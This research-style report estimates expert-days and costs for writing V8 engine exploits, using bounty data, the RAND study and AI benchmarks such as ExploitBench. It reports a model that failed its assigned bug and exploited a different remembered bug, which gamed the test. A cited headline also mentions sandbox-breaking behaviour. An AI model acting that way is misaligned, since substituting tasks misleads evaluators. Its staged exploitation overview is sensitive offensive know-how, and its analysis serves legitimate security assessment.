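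CTF players win by reading a secret, called a flag, from the target machine. Burnett pointed out that the program can crash immediately afterwards without penalty, whereas a Pwn2Own exploit has to repair the damage it does so that the target keeps running. CTF times therefore also leave out most of the work on reliability.

Finally, CTF players work in teams. One player can study the bug while another prepares the later stages of the exploit, and someone else can take over when a teammate gets tired. An expert working alone would have to do these jobs one after another, so a bug that takes a team two days could take one person a week or more.

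## What do bug-bounty exploit submissions show about time and price?

Bug bounties pay outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. Google has also paid for working exploits of V8 bugs, including bugs it had already fixed. These bugs arose naturally rather than being planted for a contest, so the dates and prices of their exploits are relevant to how long a first exploit takes. The evidence is limited because few of the dates are public and the prices depend on what Google wants as well as on the hours of work.

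### How v8CTF works

v8CTF opened on 6 October 2023. Google runs a copy of V8 on its own servers with a flag for entrants to steal, and pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of a bug in that copy. It wanted to learn how outsiders attack V8 and to try out new defences on real exploits, according to Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023). Exploits for known bugs are useful for both purposes, so Google accepts them.

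The 2023 rules, quoted in Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome's V8 engine, Google Cloud's KVM*, require an exploit to work at least 80% of the time and to take less than five minutes on average. RET2's Safari attack worked about 85% of the time, so it would have been reliable enough. ExploitBench is stricter because it requires success in all three runs, which an exploit that works 80% of the time would achieve only about half the time.

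An entry counts as a zero-day if the entrant also reported the bug, and as an n-day otherwise, according to the rules quoted by SecurityWeek. Someone who finds and exploits a V8 bug can also claim a bounty for reporting it through the Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program.

AI-written reports have since disrupted some of Google's other bounties. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software programme after a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). v8CTF is less vulnerable to this problem because entrants must submit a flag, which they can't get by writing a plausible but false report. The $10,000 reward dates from 2023, and changes to other programmes don't show whether v8CTF still pays it.

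### What the submission dates show

CTFIOT's *Start Your Engines*, a repost of the first v8CTF winner's account, describes 48 hours of trial and error. That could mean two expert-days if the winner worked eight hours a day, or six if the winner worked all 48 hours. Exodus's three days fall within this range, while RET2's 12.5 expert-days are at least twice as long.

The author had some of the same advantages as Exodus. The bug came from V8's public history and had looked easy to exploit. Google's fix included a test that triggered it, so the author could start on the exploit immediately and leave the root cause for later. Getting access inside the heap sandbox was straightforward. Escaping it was the hardest part, because recent changes had broken the published methods. The heap sandbox was still unfinished in 2023, so the same job might take longer today.

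madStacks, in *v8CTF submission 45ff096edfe1*, describes what is evidently the same exploit. This entry in Google's public record names the bug and outlines the exploit, but it gives no dates or working hours. Without the winner's longer account, nobody could tell that the work took 48 hours.

Two other accepted entries are harder to use:

- The second valid submission exploited another known bug and worked nearly 100% of the time, according to *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk. The abstract doesn't say how long the exploit took.
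- A zero-day entry from the security firm Zellic was confirmed on 6 March 2025, according to Sakura, in *Fuzzing to Zero-Day*. Sakura does not say when the team found or reported the bug.

Sakura reports that the team reached fakeobj by following a hunch, before it had analysed the root cause. Sakura also says that V8 type confusions have become so formulaic that exploiting them feels like muscle memory. An expert who recognises the kind of bug may therefore finish stage 3 quickly and return to stage 2 afterwards.

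These three entries give only one working time and one exact date, too little to calculate a median or a spread for the days from fix to exploit or from report to exploit.

Even a complete set of dates could be misleading about how long an exploit took to write. More than two weeks passed between v8CTF's launch and the first flag, but the winner spent most of that time on other things. For a zero-day, the dates can understate the time, because someone can finish the exploit before reporting the bug and then submit both on the same day.

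Acceptance dates also leave out slower and abandoned attempts. Only the first exploit for a bug earns the reward, so anyone who finishes later has little reason to submit one, and people who give up leave no record. Some authors may also hold back a finished exploit because submitting it shows Google how it works. An author with a private way out of the heap sandbox may prefer to save it for another bug.

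The main Chrome bounty could provide better dates, because it lets researchers report a bug first and send the exploit later. Google encourages this so that it can start on the fix. At the end of 2024, Google expected the exploit within six weeks of the report and offered to discuss extensions, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Six weeks is 30 expert-days of full-time work, or 54 to 108 hours (about 7 to 14 expert-days) at the evening and weekend pace that doar-e planned. The six weeks are an allowance rather than an average, but they suggest that Google did not expect every exploit to take only a few days.

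Google opens most Chrome bug reports to the public 14 weeks after fixing the bug. Someone could use these reports to record when each reporter sent the crash and when they sent the exploit. The intervals would still be in calendar days, but they would start at roughly the right point.

According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports to its main bounty programme that arrive from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It expects to publish the first in early 2027. v8CTF's original reward of $10,000 would meet that threshold, but it is unclear from the announcement whether v8CTF is included.

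### What Chrome has paid for exploits

Chrome's bounty used to pay much more for a report with an exploit than for one without. The table compares Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in early 2025, with the new rates in Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay, offers up to $20,000* (2026).

| What the researcher shows | Early 2025 | From 13 October 2026 |
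|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption in the renderer, basic report | Up to $7,000 | $2,000 base reward |
| Controlled write in the renderer | Up to $50,000 | Up to $8,000 |
| Code execution in the renderer | Up to $55,000 | No separate reward listed |
| Memory corruption outside the V8 heap sandbox | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Controlled write outside the V8 heap sandbox | $20,000 | $5,000 |

In early 2025, most of the extra money was for demonstrating a controlled write, which is the ability to change memory at an address the exploit writer chooses. Going on to code execution raised the maximum reward by only $5,000. This fits Exodus's observation that the later parts of an exploit are relatively easy to reuse.

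Researchers could submit a working exploit for a higher reward even after Google had fixed the bug and decided the original payment. Without a full exploit, a report of a V8 bug that had reached Chrome's stable release could still earn up to $20,000 if it showed convincingly that the bug was exploitable, for example by analysing how it could lead to type confusion.

The rewards for escaping the heap sandbox are separate and do not require an ordinary V8 bug. Researchers get a special build of V8 that lets them read and change any memory inside the sandbox, and they must corrupt memory outside it, so the reward is for stage 5 alone. In early 2025, a controlled write outside the sandbox earned twice as much as a complete v8CTF exploit. One possible reason is that a v8CTF entrant could reuse a known escape if it still worked on the deployed version, while the sandbox reward required a new one.

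Google cut many of these payments on 30 April 2026. It ended the extra rewards for code execution and for reading and writing arbitrary memory in the renderer, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). Google had introduced these rewards to encourage submissions and confirm that bugs were exploitable. It said AI had made such finds "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that researchers noticed some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size.

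In October Google reversed part of the cut by raising the base reward for memory corruption from $500 to $2,000. It also set a flat reward of $4,000 for logic bugs in V8. A researcher no longer has much financial reason to turn a V8 crash into an exploit for the Chrome bounty, so future reports may contain fewer exploits.

Google's explanation is good evidence that these exploits have become easier to write, since Google receives them, but it doesn't show how many days AI saves. Google also had other reasons to stop paying for proof that a bug is exploitable. If it can fix every plausible bug quickly, it has less need to know which ones are exploitable.

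### What a day of expert work costs

Suppose a day of an expert's work costs $1,500, though this isn't a measured market rate. That comes to $330,000 for a year of 220 working days, which would have to cover salary, taxes, benefits and equipment. A contractor would also need to cover unpaid time between jobs. A range of $1,000 to $3,000 a day, or $220,000 to $660,000 a year, allows for some of the uncertainty.

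Bounty winners' earnings are a rough check. The first v8CTF winner earned $10,000 for two to six expert-days, or about $1,700 to $5,000 a day. Calif collected $117,000 in Chrome rewards for an attack that took three part-time people three months. If they had worked full time, they would have spent 195 person-days and earned $600 each per day. At a quarter of full time, they would have earned about $2,400 per person-day.

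Neither example gives a typical wage for writing exploits. Calif's total covers finding five bugs and attacking another part of Chrome, and it doesn't subtract the cost of the AI tools. Both examples also come from winners. Someone who spends a week on an exploit and loses the race earns nothing, so the average bounty hunter makes less per day than they do.

At $1,500 a day, the first v8CTF exploit would have cost $3,000 to $9,000 in labour. Exodus's exploit, at three to nine expert-days, would have cost $4,500 to $13,500, and RET2's would have cost $18,750. These figures exclude failed attempts and training.

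### Working back from the reward to the time

At the same rate, v8CTF's $10,000 pays for 6.7 days of work. To infer from this that the exploits take less than a week, we have to assume that entrants are motivated by the money and expect to win.

An entrant who cares only about money should start if the expected number of days is less than *pR/w*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *R* is the reward and *w* is the value of a day's work. The table shows this limit for a $10,000 reward.

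| Value of a day's work | Certain to win | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 days | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| $1,500 | 6.7 days | 3.3 days | 1.7 days |
| $3,000 | 3.3 days | 1.7 days | 0.8 days |

The chance of winning a bounty can be well below 100%, because the bug may turn out to be unexploitable or somebody else may finish first. Competition has grown in Google's bounties generally. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. By March 2026, Chrome had received more outside reports than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

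The limit also applies only to the time an entrant expects to need at the start, and the work can take longer. An entrant might plan for five days, spend ten, and then expect to finish in two more. Continuing makes sense, because $10,000 is good pay for two days. If that estimate is right, the exploit will have taken 12 days, almost twice the limit at $1,500 a day for someone certain to win.

Many entrants want something other than money. The first v8CTF winner enjoyed writing V8 exploits and had not finished one that year. Calif started its project for fun and says it has no financial motive. Sakura's account ends with an invitation to hire Zellic, so the entry also advertised the company. People who work in their spare time, or live where pay is lower, may value a day's work at much less than $1,500.

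One exploit could also earn more than one reward. In early 2025, someone who found and exploited a V8 bug could in principle collect up to $55,000 from the Chrome bounty and another $10,000 from v8CTF. At $1,500 a day, the combined $65,000 pays for 43 days of work. An estimate based on the v8CTF reward alone would be less than a week for the same work.

So v8CTF's $10,000 reward does not put a firm upper limit on how long an exploit takes to write. People have claimed the reward, which is consistent with exploits taking days or a few weeks, but the winner's 48 hours are much better evidence.

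### Why brokers' prices are a poor guide

Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities and exploits that their customers use to attack people. Google concedes in its FAQ that brokers may pay more than it does, but says that people who sell to them have to keep quiet and that the exploits may be used against activists or dissidents. Google also refuses to reward bugs that researchers have shared with a broker. A broker's price therefore has to cover the lost bounty and publicity as well as the work.

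People who buy exploits are paying for access to other people's computers. RAND, a research institute, found that labour accounts for only a minority of a zero-day exploit's price. An exploit for a bug with a public fix can take as much work as one for a secret bug, and v8CTF pays the same for both. But the exploit for the fixed bug is worth much less to an attacker, because it works only until users update. Google is testing two security releases a week, according to Help Net Security, which would shorten that period further.

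Bounties can also depend on how many exploits a company will pay for. In April 2026 Google limited its bonuses for a full attack on Chrome, worth up to $250,000 each, to four. By October it had awarded all four, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). A fifth team could do the same work and get no bonus.

Unlike a broker's customer, an assessor who needs a reference exploit can use one for an old bug that Google has already fixed, and doesn't need to keep it secret from Google. The assessor is mainly buying an expert's time and has to pay for it even when the attempt fails, which a bounty programme does not.

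## How many expert-days should one expect, and why do bugs differ so much?

An expert working without AI should expect to take about eight days to turn an exploitable crash into code execution in an engine without the V8 heap sandbox, though anything from three to 20 days would be unsurprising. With the sandbox on, the total is about ten days for someone who already knows a way out of it and nearly 30 for someone who has to find one. These estimates rest on a few exploit authors' accounts and a good deal of judgement, because the larger studies of exploits measure something else.

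### One group's private records

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed the records of a private research group they call BUSBY. The records cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The median time from finding a bug to having a fully working exploit was 22 days, based on the 159 exploits with both dates recorded.

| Days from bug to working exploit | Exploits | Share |
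|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 55 | 35% |
| 10 to 20 | 21 | 13% |
| 20 to 30 | 31 | 19% |
| 30 to 60 | 25 | 16% |
| 60 to 90 | 11 | 7% |
| More than 90 | 16 | 10% |

The exploits took between one and 955 days. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an exploit might take a long time because it needs more than one bug, or because a customer wants it to work on several versions of the target. The two slowest exploits, which took at least two years each, had reliability problems, and one kept working in the lab but not on real targets.

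Ablon and Bogart measure the gap between two dates, not the time spent working. To estimate labour costs, they remove weekends and treat the median gap as 15.7 working days for one full-time person. The real effort could be much lower, because an analyst might try a bug for a month, get nowhere and put it aside until a customer asked for it. It could also be higher, because exploit writers often work in pairs or teams.

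They assumed a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads, or about $800 per working day. At that rate, the median exploit cost about $12,700 in labour, counting from when the group had the bug. At $1,500 a day, it would have cost about $23,600.

Few of BUSBY's exploits closely resembled an engine exploit. According to Ablon's slides for a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, only 25 were client-side, the class that includes attacks on browsers. The records also end before V8 had its heap sandbox. An exploit counted as finished only when it was fully functional, which can take more work than a first exploit.

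Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year, or one every 65 working days. In their interviews, finding a bug took about a month on average, or 21 working days. Adding BUSBY's 15.7 days for writing the exploit gives about 37, which leaves 28 of the 65 days unexplained. Holidays and maintaining old exploits would account for some of those days, but the team probably spent many of them on bugs that led to nothing it could sell.

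### Dates of first attacks

Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, tracks how soon attackers use a vulnerability after its fix comes out. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers used most of them before a patch existed. The other 42%, or about 25, were n-days, meaning they were first used after a patch came out.

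*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as showing that 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mandiant's own percentages imply that attackers used about 16 of the 25 within a month of the patch and only about nine later. Attackers first used 12% of the vulnerabilities within a week of the patch and another 15% between a week and a month after it. These must be shares of all 60, since no whole number of vulnerabilities is 15% of 25, so they come to about seven and nine vulnerabilities.

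Either way, the count doesn't measure how long anyone worked on an exploit. One of the vulnerabilities that attackers were first seen using in 2019 dated from 2010, but the exploit presumably didn't take nine years to write. Attackers may have had no use for it earlier, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. Also, most of the 60 vulnerabilities were in Microsoft products rather than JavaScript engines.

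Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the latest figure at minus seven days, meaning that attacks now typically come before the patch. Because this average can be negative, it does not measure how long experts work on an exploit.

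The fall doesn't show that attackers have become quicker at using fixed bugs. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities Mandiant studied for 2023 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Attackers used 29% of the n-days within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. The counts for 2018–19 work out at about 28% and 64%. Instead, very late attacks became rarer, as only two n-days in 2023 went unexploited for more than six months, and zero-days made up a larger share of the total.

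Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to catalogued vulnerabilities and found that 14% were published before the patch and half within a month after it. But an author can finish an exploit long before publishing it, or start long after the patch, so these dates don't measure how long the work took.

### Correcting for abandoned attempts

All of these datasets include times only for finished exploits. BUSBY did not exploit every vulnerability in its records, according to Ablon, but nobody has published how long it spent on the failures. Leaving out abandoned attempts makes exploit writing look faster than it is.

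Suppose experts try to exploit five bugs. They succeed on three, after 3, 7 and 20 days, and give up on the other two, after 10 and 30 days. The median of the successes is 7 days, but the median for all five bugs must be higher, because three of the five attempts lasted longer than 7 days.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, counts each abandoned attempt for as long as it lasted. Each time an attempt succeeds, the method multiplies the estimated share of bugs without an exploit by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts still running just before the success. When someone gives up, the estimate stays the same, but that attempt is no longer included in *n*.

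| Day | What happens | Attempts running just before | Estimated share still without an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Success | 5 | 100% × 4/5 = 80% |
| 7 | Success | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 10 | Expert gives up | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | Success | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 30 | Expert gives up | 1 | 30% |

The median is day 20, the first day on which the share is 50% or less. That is almost three times the median of the successes alone.

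Five attempts are far too few for a precise answer. If the expert who gave up on day 10 would have succeeded on day 12, the true median for these bugs is 12 days. If that bug needed more than 20 days, the median is 20. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore at the top of the possible range here, and the simple median of 7 is below it.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the abandoned bugs were no harder than the ones people were still working on. This is reasonable if work stopped because a contest ended or a contract ran out. But experts often give up because a bug looks hopeless, and then the method will tend to underestimate the time needed. Some abandoned bugs may have no exploit, so it may be impossible to calculate an average time for the whole group.

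For budgeting, it is simpler to divide the total days spent by the number of exploits. The five attempts took 70 days and produced three exploits, or about 23 days per exploit, even though the successful attempts averaged 10 days.

Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long vulnerabilities stay secret, but not how long exploits take to write. Accounting for abandoned attempts could raise their 22-day median for writing an exploit. Suppose BUSBY's 159 exploits came from 212 attempts, and analysts abandoned the other 53 after 31 days each. The median would rise to about 30 calendar days. If analysts had abandoned half of all attempts after 31 days each, it would be between 40 and 50 days. These failure rates are invented, but they suggest that even many failures would only roughly double the median.

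### An estimate for each stage

None of the exploit writers timed the stages separately, so the table's division of time between stages is a judgement, even where there is evidence for the total. The estimates assume that the bug is exploitable and that the expert starts with a crash, has no fix to study and works without AI. Each range should cover about four in five such bugs.

| Work | Typical expert-days | Range | Basis |
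|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and root cause | 2 | 0.5–7 | Some data: RET2 reports minutes for some bugs and several days for others |
| addrof and fakeobj | 4 | 1–12 | Mostly judgement |
| From there to code execution, heap sandbox off | 2 | 1–4 | Judgement, supported by authors' reuse of old code |
| Total, heap sandbox off | 8 | 3–20 | Data from two exploits, adjusted by judgement |
| Extra for the heap sandbox, escape known | 2 | 1–5 | One account and judgement |
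| Total, heap sandbox on, escape known | 10 | 4–25 | Mostly judgement |
| Extra for the heap sandbox, no escape known | 20 | 5–60 | Judgement, guided by how long bugs take to find |
| Total, heap sandbox on, no escape known | 28 | 10–70 | Mostly judgement |

The estimate of the total with the sandbox off has the best support. Exodus needed three to nine expert-days when it had a fix and a test, and RET2 needed 12.5 when it had only an unexplained crash. A fresh crash should usually take longer than Exodus's hand-picked bug but less time than RET2's, which was unusually obscure and whose 12.5 days included work on reliability. Eight days is a guess at the middle. It is about half of BUSBY's 15.7 working days, which is plausible because BUSBY's figure includes idle time and reflects a higher standard of finish.

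Half of the eight days are for addrof and fakeobj because the first useful memory corruption is often the hardest part. The total ranges are slightly narrower than the sums of the stage ranges because few bugs are quick or slow at every stage. The estimates exclude the work of making an exploit succeed nearly every time, which might add a day for a stable bug and a week or more for one that depends on timing.

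The two extra days for a known escape assume that it still works on the target version of V8 and only needs adapting to the new bug. The first v8CTF winner wrote the whole exploit in two to six expert-days with the heap sandbox on, but had a fix to start from, the bug looked easy, and the sandbox was still unfinished.

Without a known escape, the expert has to find a second vulnerability. Exploit developers and others interviewed by Ablon and Bogart said that finding a bug took two weeks to three months, and about a month on average. The 20 extra days are based on these figures, which cover many kinds of software. V8's developers built the heap sandbox specifically to withstand such attacks, so finding a hole in it could take longer, but an expert who has escaped it before would know where to look. The expert can also reuse an escape with other bugs until Google fixes it.

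A new defence doesn't necessarily slow down people who can choose their bugs. Ablon and Bogart explain that until about 2007, exploit writers favoured overflows in the stack, a relatively simple region of memory. After software makers added protections for the stack, exploit writers turned to the heap, which was more complex but less well protected. The time BUSBY took to develop an exploit did not change. An expert who has to exploit a particular V8 crash can't switch targets like this.

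For a crash of unknown value, the expected effort also depends on what share of crashes are exploitable. People in the field gave Ablon and Bogart differing estimates of the share that become useful exploitable vulnerabilities: 0.5–1%, 15–20% and 25–30%. One researcher, whose search method avoided many useless bugs, put it as high as 50%.

If one crash in four is exploitable, and an expert spends three days on each unexploitable crash before giving up, one exploit takes 17 days of work, with eight spent on the exploitable bug and nine on the three failures. If only one in a hundred is exploitable, the total is 305 days. At those odds, an expert would have to reject most crashes within an hour or two.

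### Why one bug takes three days and another takes 20

A specialist might need three days to exploit a compiler type confusion that corrupts memory on every run, especially if they can study the fix. They might need 20 days, or never succeed, if the bug depends on timing, rarely causes a crash and gives them little control over what it corrupts.

The time needed to exploit a bug varies greatly, even when the same worker has the same kind of information about each one. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, without Mozilla's tests for them. The model produced a crash for 14 of the bugs and an exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and the model had all eight after about 12 hours. AI hours don't convert into expert-days, but the successes alone suggest a wider relative spread than the range of three to 20 days, and including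 the failures would widen it further.

A bug that depends on timing can add days both to finding the cause and to making the exploit reliable. If a crash happens on every run, an expert can repeat it while narrowing down the cause, which RET2 could not do with its intermittent crash. Ablon and Bogart note that timing bugs require keeping track of several paths through the code at once, which suits some researchers better than others. An exploit for such a bug may also fail on a busier machine because the steps no longer happen in the expected order.

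The fix mostly saves time on finding the root cause, which might take a day or two for a typical bug and a week for an obscure one. Without a test, the expert still has to work out how to trigger the bug, unless they started from a crash. Even the fix and a crash together don't guarantee an exploit. Xiao and colleagues' model had both for 14 bugs and failed to exploit six.

An expert also needs to know whether the bug corrupts memory in the release build, because a crash in a debug build may be only a failed internal check. Lee and Brumley give the model both builds of V8, each with and without a tool that detects memory errors, so that it can compare them. If the release build keeps running without corrupting memory, the expert has to look for another input that makes the same bug corrupt it. This can take days, and such an input may not exist. The search can be worthwhile, though, since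 GPT-5.4 wrote an exploit starting from such a debug-build crash in tests by Wang and colleagues.

Once a bug corrupts memory, the time to reach addrof and fakeobj depends largely on how much the exploit author controls. The work is easiest when the author can choose both what the engine writes and where. If the bug always writes the same value to the same place, the author has to find a way to make that one change useful. Even a small restriction can ruin a plan. For example, a single bit that was always set blocked RET2's sandbox escape.

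The kind of bug matters partly because it affects this control. Experts already know how to get from many type confusions to addrof and fakeobj, whereas a bug in the garbage collector may first need days of work to produce a predictable effect. BUSBY's records are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. Ablon found no statistically significant link between a vulnerability's characteristics and the time to exploit it, probably because there was too little data. The study's categories were also so broad that "memory corruption", for example, could include both easy and very hard engine bugs.

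The choice of expert may matter as much as the choice of bug. Of the 21 BUSBY researchers whose output Ablon and Bogart chart, three produced 92 exploits, or 45% of the total. One of the three wrote 41, all for Linux. Specialists like this can reuse parts of their earlier exploits, so BUSBY's median partly reflects the speed of a few prolific people working on familiar software. Someone experienced with browsers but new to a particular engine should probably plan for the upper half of the range. However, Burnett's quick success with an unfamiliar Safari compiler shows that knowledge of similar bugs can make up for much of the difference.

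## How far has AI cut the time and cost?

AI has cut the time to exploit many V8 bugs from days to hours. In a test published in May 2026, a model exploited V8 bugs with public fixes for about $1,390 each, including failed attempts. That is less than one expert-day at $1,500. Newer models succeed more often, but many of their attempts on recent bugs still fail, and an expert then has to do the work. There is less evidence about fresh crashes because the test with the best cost data gives the model the fix.

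### Results from autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of 41 known V8 bugs. It did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each bug, combined the progress from all five, and gave full marks for code execution, so a score of 100% means that Astra achieved code execution at least once on every bug. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 78.5% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

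OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score may be inflated, because the model's training data may have included information about these old bugs. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given. It then recalled a different V8 bug that was also in the old version of the engine, and used that one to reach code execution. The score therefore doesn't mean that Astra can exploit all 41 bugs.

To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. These figures are probably success rates averaged over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 is not a whole number. If so, they don't show how many bugs Astra exploited at least once.

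Astra's memory of old bugs may explain only part of the drop from 100% to 39%. A model that succeeded in 39% of independent attempts on every bug would exploit about 92% of the bugs at least once in five tries. The newer test also requires code execution in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8 alone. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution under the test's rules, so a perfect score may be impossible.

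Some attempts counted as failures were cut off before they finished. Sol scored 5.5% in runs limited to 300 turns and 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits.

OpenAI also timed Astra on a harder job: finding unknown bugs in a widely used browser and turning them into an attack that ran code outside the sandbox. Experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

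Those 41 hours include finding the bugs and escaping the browser's sandbox, neither of which is part of a first exploit. But Astra could run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job), so the total machine time may have been far more than 41 hours. OpenAI doesn't give the cost. This was a single success, and attempts on other browsers might take much longer.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). The estimate covers many kinds of security task, so the saving on engine exploits could be larger or smaller. Irregular saw Astra succeed against some browsers, but not against any target that Irregular considered fully hardened.

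Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and the Firefox 147 test. The clearest published gains for its successor, Mythos 5.2, are in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many it could exploit.

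### How ExploitBench works

The most detailed figures on time and cost are for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley tested it and eight publicly available models with V8's heap sandbox on. For each bug, they gave each model a short description, the fix, V8's source code, and builds from before and after the fix. They did not provide a crashing input or an exploit to copy, although many of the fixes included a test that triggers the bug.

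Each model had three runs at each bug, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is a round of thinking followed by one tool use, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because some companies' models respond much more slowly than others for reasons unrelated to skill.

Software built into V8 checks 16 steps automatically:

- two for running the faulty code
- three for triggering the bug
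- four for abilities inside the heap sandbox, including addrof and fakeobj
- five for learning about, reading and changing memory outside it
- two for taking control of the engine and executing code.

To check addrof, for example, the software creates a new object and compares its real address with the one the exploit reports. The addresses change between rounds, so a model can't pass by copying one that worked before. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

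In the main condition, in which the models worked without coaching, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs, and the other eight models did not reach it on any. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one bug when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

| What Mythos Preview achieved | Bugs, out of 41 | Average time to the first step at this level |
|---|---|---|
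| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 21 minutes |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 38 minutes |
| Gained an ability inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Gained an ability outside the heap sandbox | 21 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Executed code | 18 | Not given |

Each average time includes only the runs that reached that level, which were 99 of the 123 for the third level and 41 for the fourth, so the averages have the same bias as a list of successful human exploits. Each time is also measured only to the first step on a level, so a model that has addrof but not fakeobj counts as having reached the third.

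Lee and Brumley don't give an average time for code execution, but say that Mythos Preview usually achieved it between turns 110 and 200 on the bugs it exploited. That range is hard to reconcile with their average of 206 turns just to gain an ability outside the heap sandbox. A few hours is a reasonable guess for how long a successful run takes.

Accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic let them use its models for free but was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Either way, the automatic grading makes the results easier to check.

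### WebAssembly bugs and compiler bugs

Several of the public models gained abilities inside the heap sandbox from type confusions in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. None did so from a bug in V8's JIT compilers.

Lee and Brumley explain that WebAssembly has a small type system and that the code involved in a WebAssembly bug tends to be in one place. The steps from the bug to a capability an attacker can use are few and well documented. A compiler bug, by contrast, can depend on several optimisations happening in a particular order, and on when the engine switches a function from the interpreter to compiled code.

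The kind of bug mattered much less for Mythos Preview. Of its 18 exploits, six were for WebAssembly type confusions, three were for a group of compiler and related bugs, and nine were for older bugs that Lee and Brumley counted separately. These counts are not success rates, because the groups may contain different numbers of bugs, but they show that a strong model can exploit more than the easiest kind.

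If a fuzzer mostly finds compiler bugs, a weaker model will do worse on those crashes than its ExploitBench average suggests.

### What each exploit cost

A run with Mythos Preview cost $203.93 on average. The 123 runs, three on each of 41 bugs, cost about $25,100 in total, or about $1,390 for each of the 18 bugs exploited.

Most of that money went on 23 bugs that the model never exploited, which took up 69 of the 123 runs. Successes could be very cheap. On one WebAssembly bug, all three runs reached code execution, at a median cost of $43.

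The next few exploits were much more expensive. Lee and Brumley repeated the test with coaching, in which the software prompted the model when it seemed stuck, stopped early or was running out of turns. These runs cost $298.59 each on average and produced exploits for 16 bugs. With and without coaching, Mythos Preview exploited 21 different bugs in total, according to Cheng and colleagues. The 123 coached runs cost about $36,700 and added only three bugs, or about $12,200 per extra bug, which would pay an expert for about eight days at $1,500 a day.

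| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Runs | Total cost | Bugs exploited | Cost per exploited bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 123 | $25,100 | 18 | $1,390 |
| With coaching | 123 | $36,700 | 16 | $2,300 |
| Both together | 246 | $61,800 | 21 | $2,940 |

The price also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 cost about $51 a run in the main condition but $10 in Codex, where it got slightly further. Lee and Brumley also found that connecting directly to the companies' models instead of through an intermediary halved the cost, because the companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

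These figures exclude the work of building the test. Someone who wants to exploit a single bug also has to set up V8, give the model the right tools and check the result. This might take a few hours per bug for a person who does it regularly.

### Exploits from Firefox fixes

In the SpiderMonkey experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 fixed bugs. The model worked on its own, without internet access, and had up to three million tokens for each attempt. It received the fix, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix.

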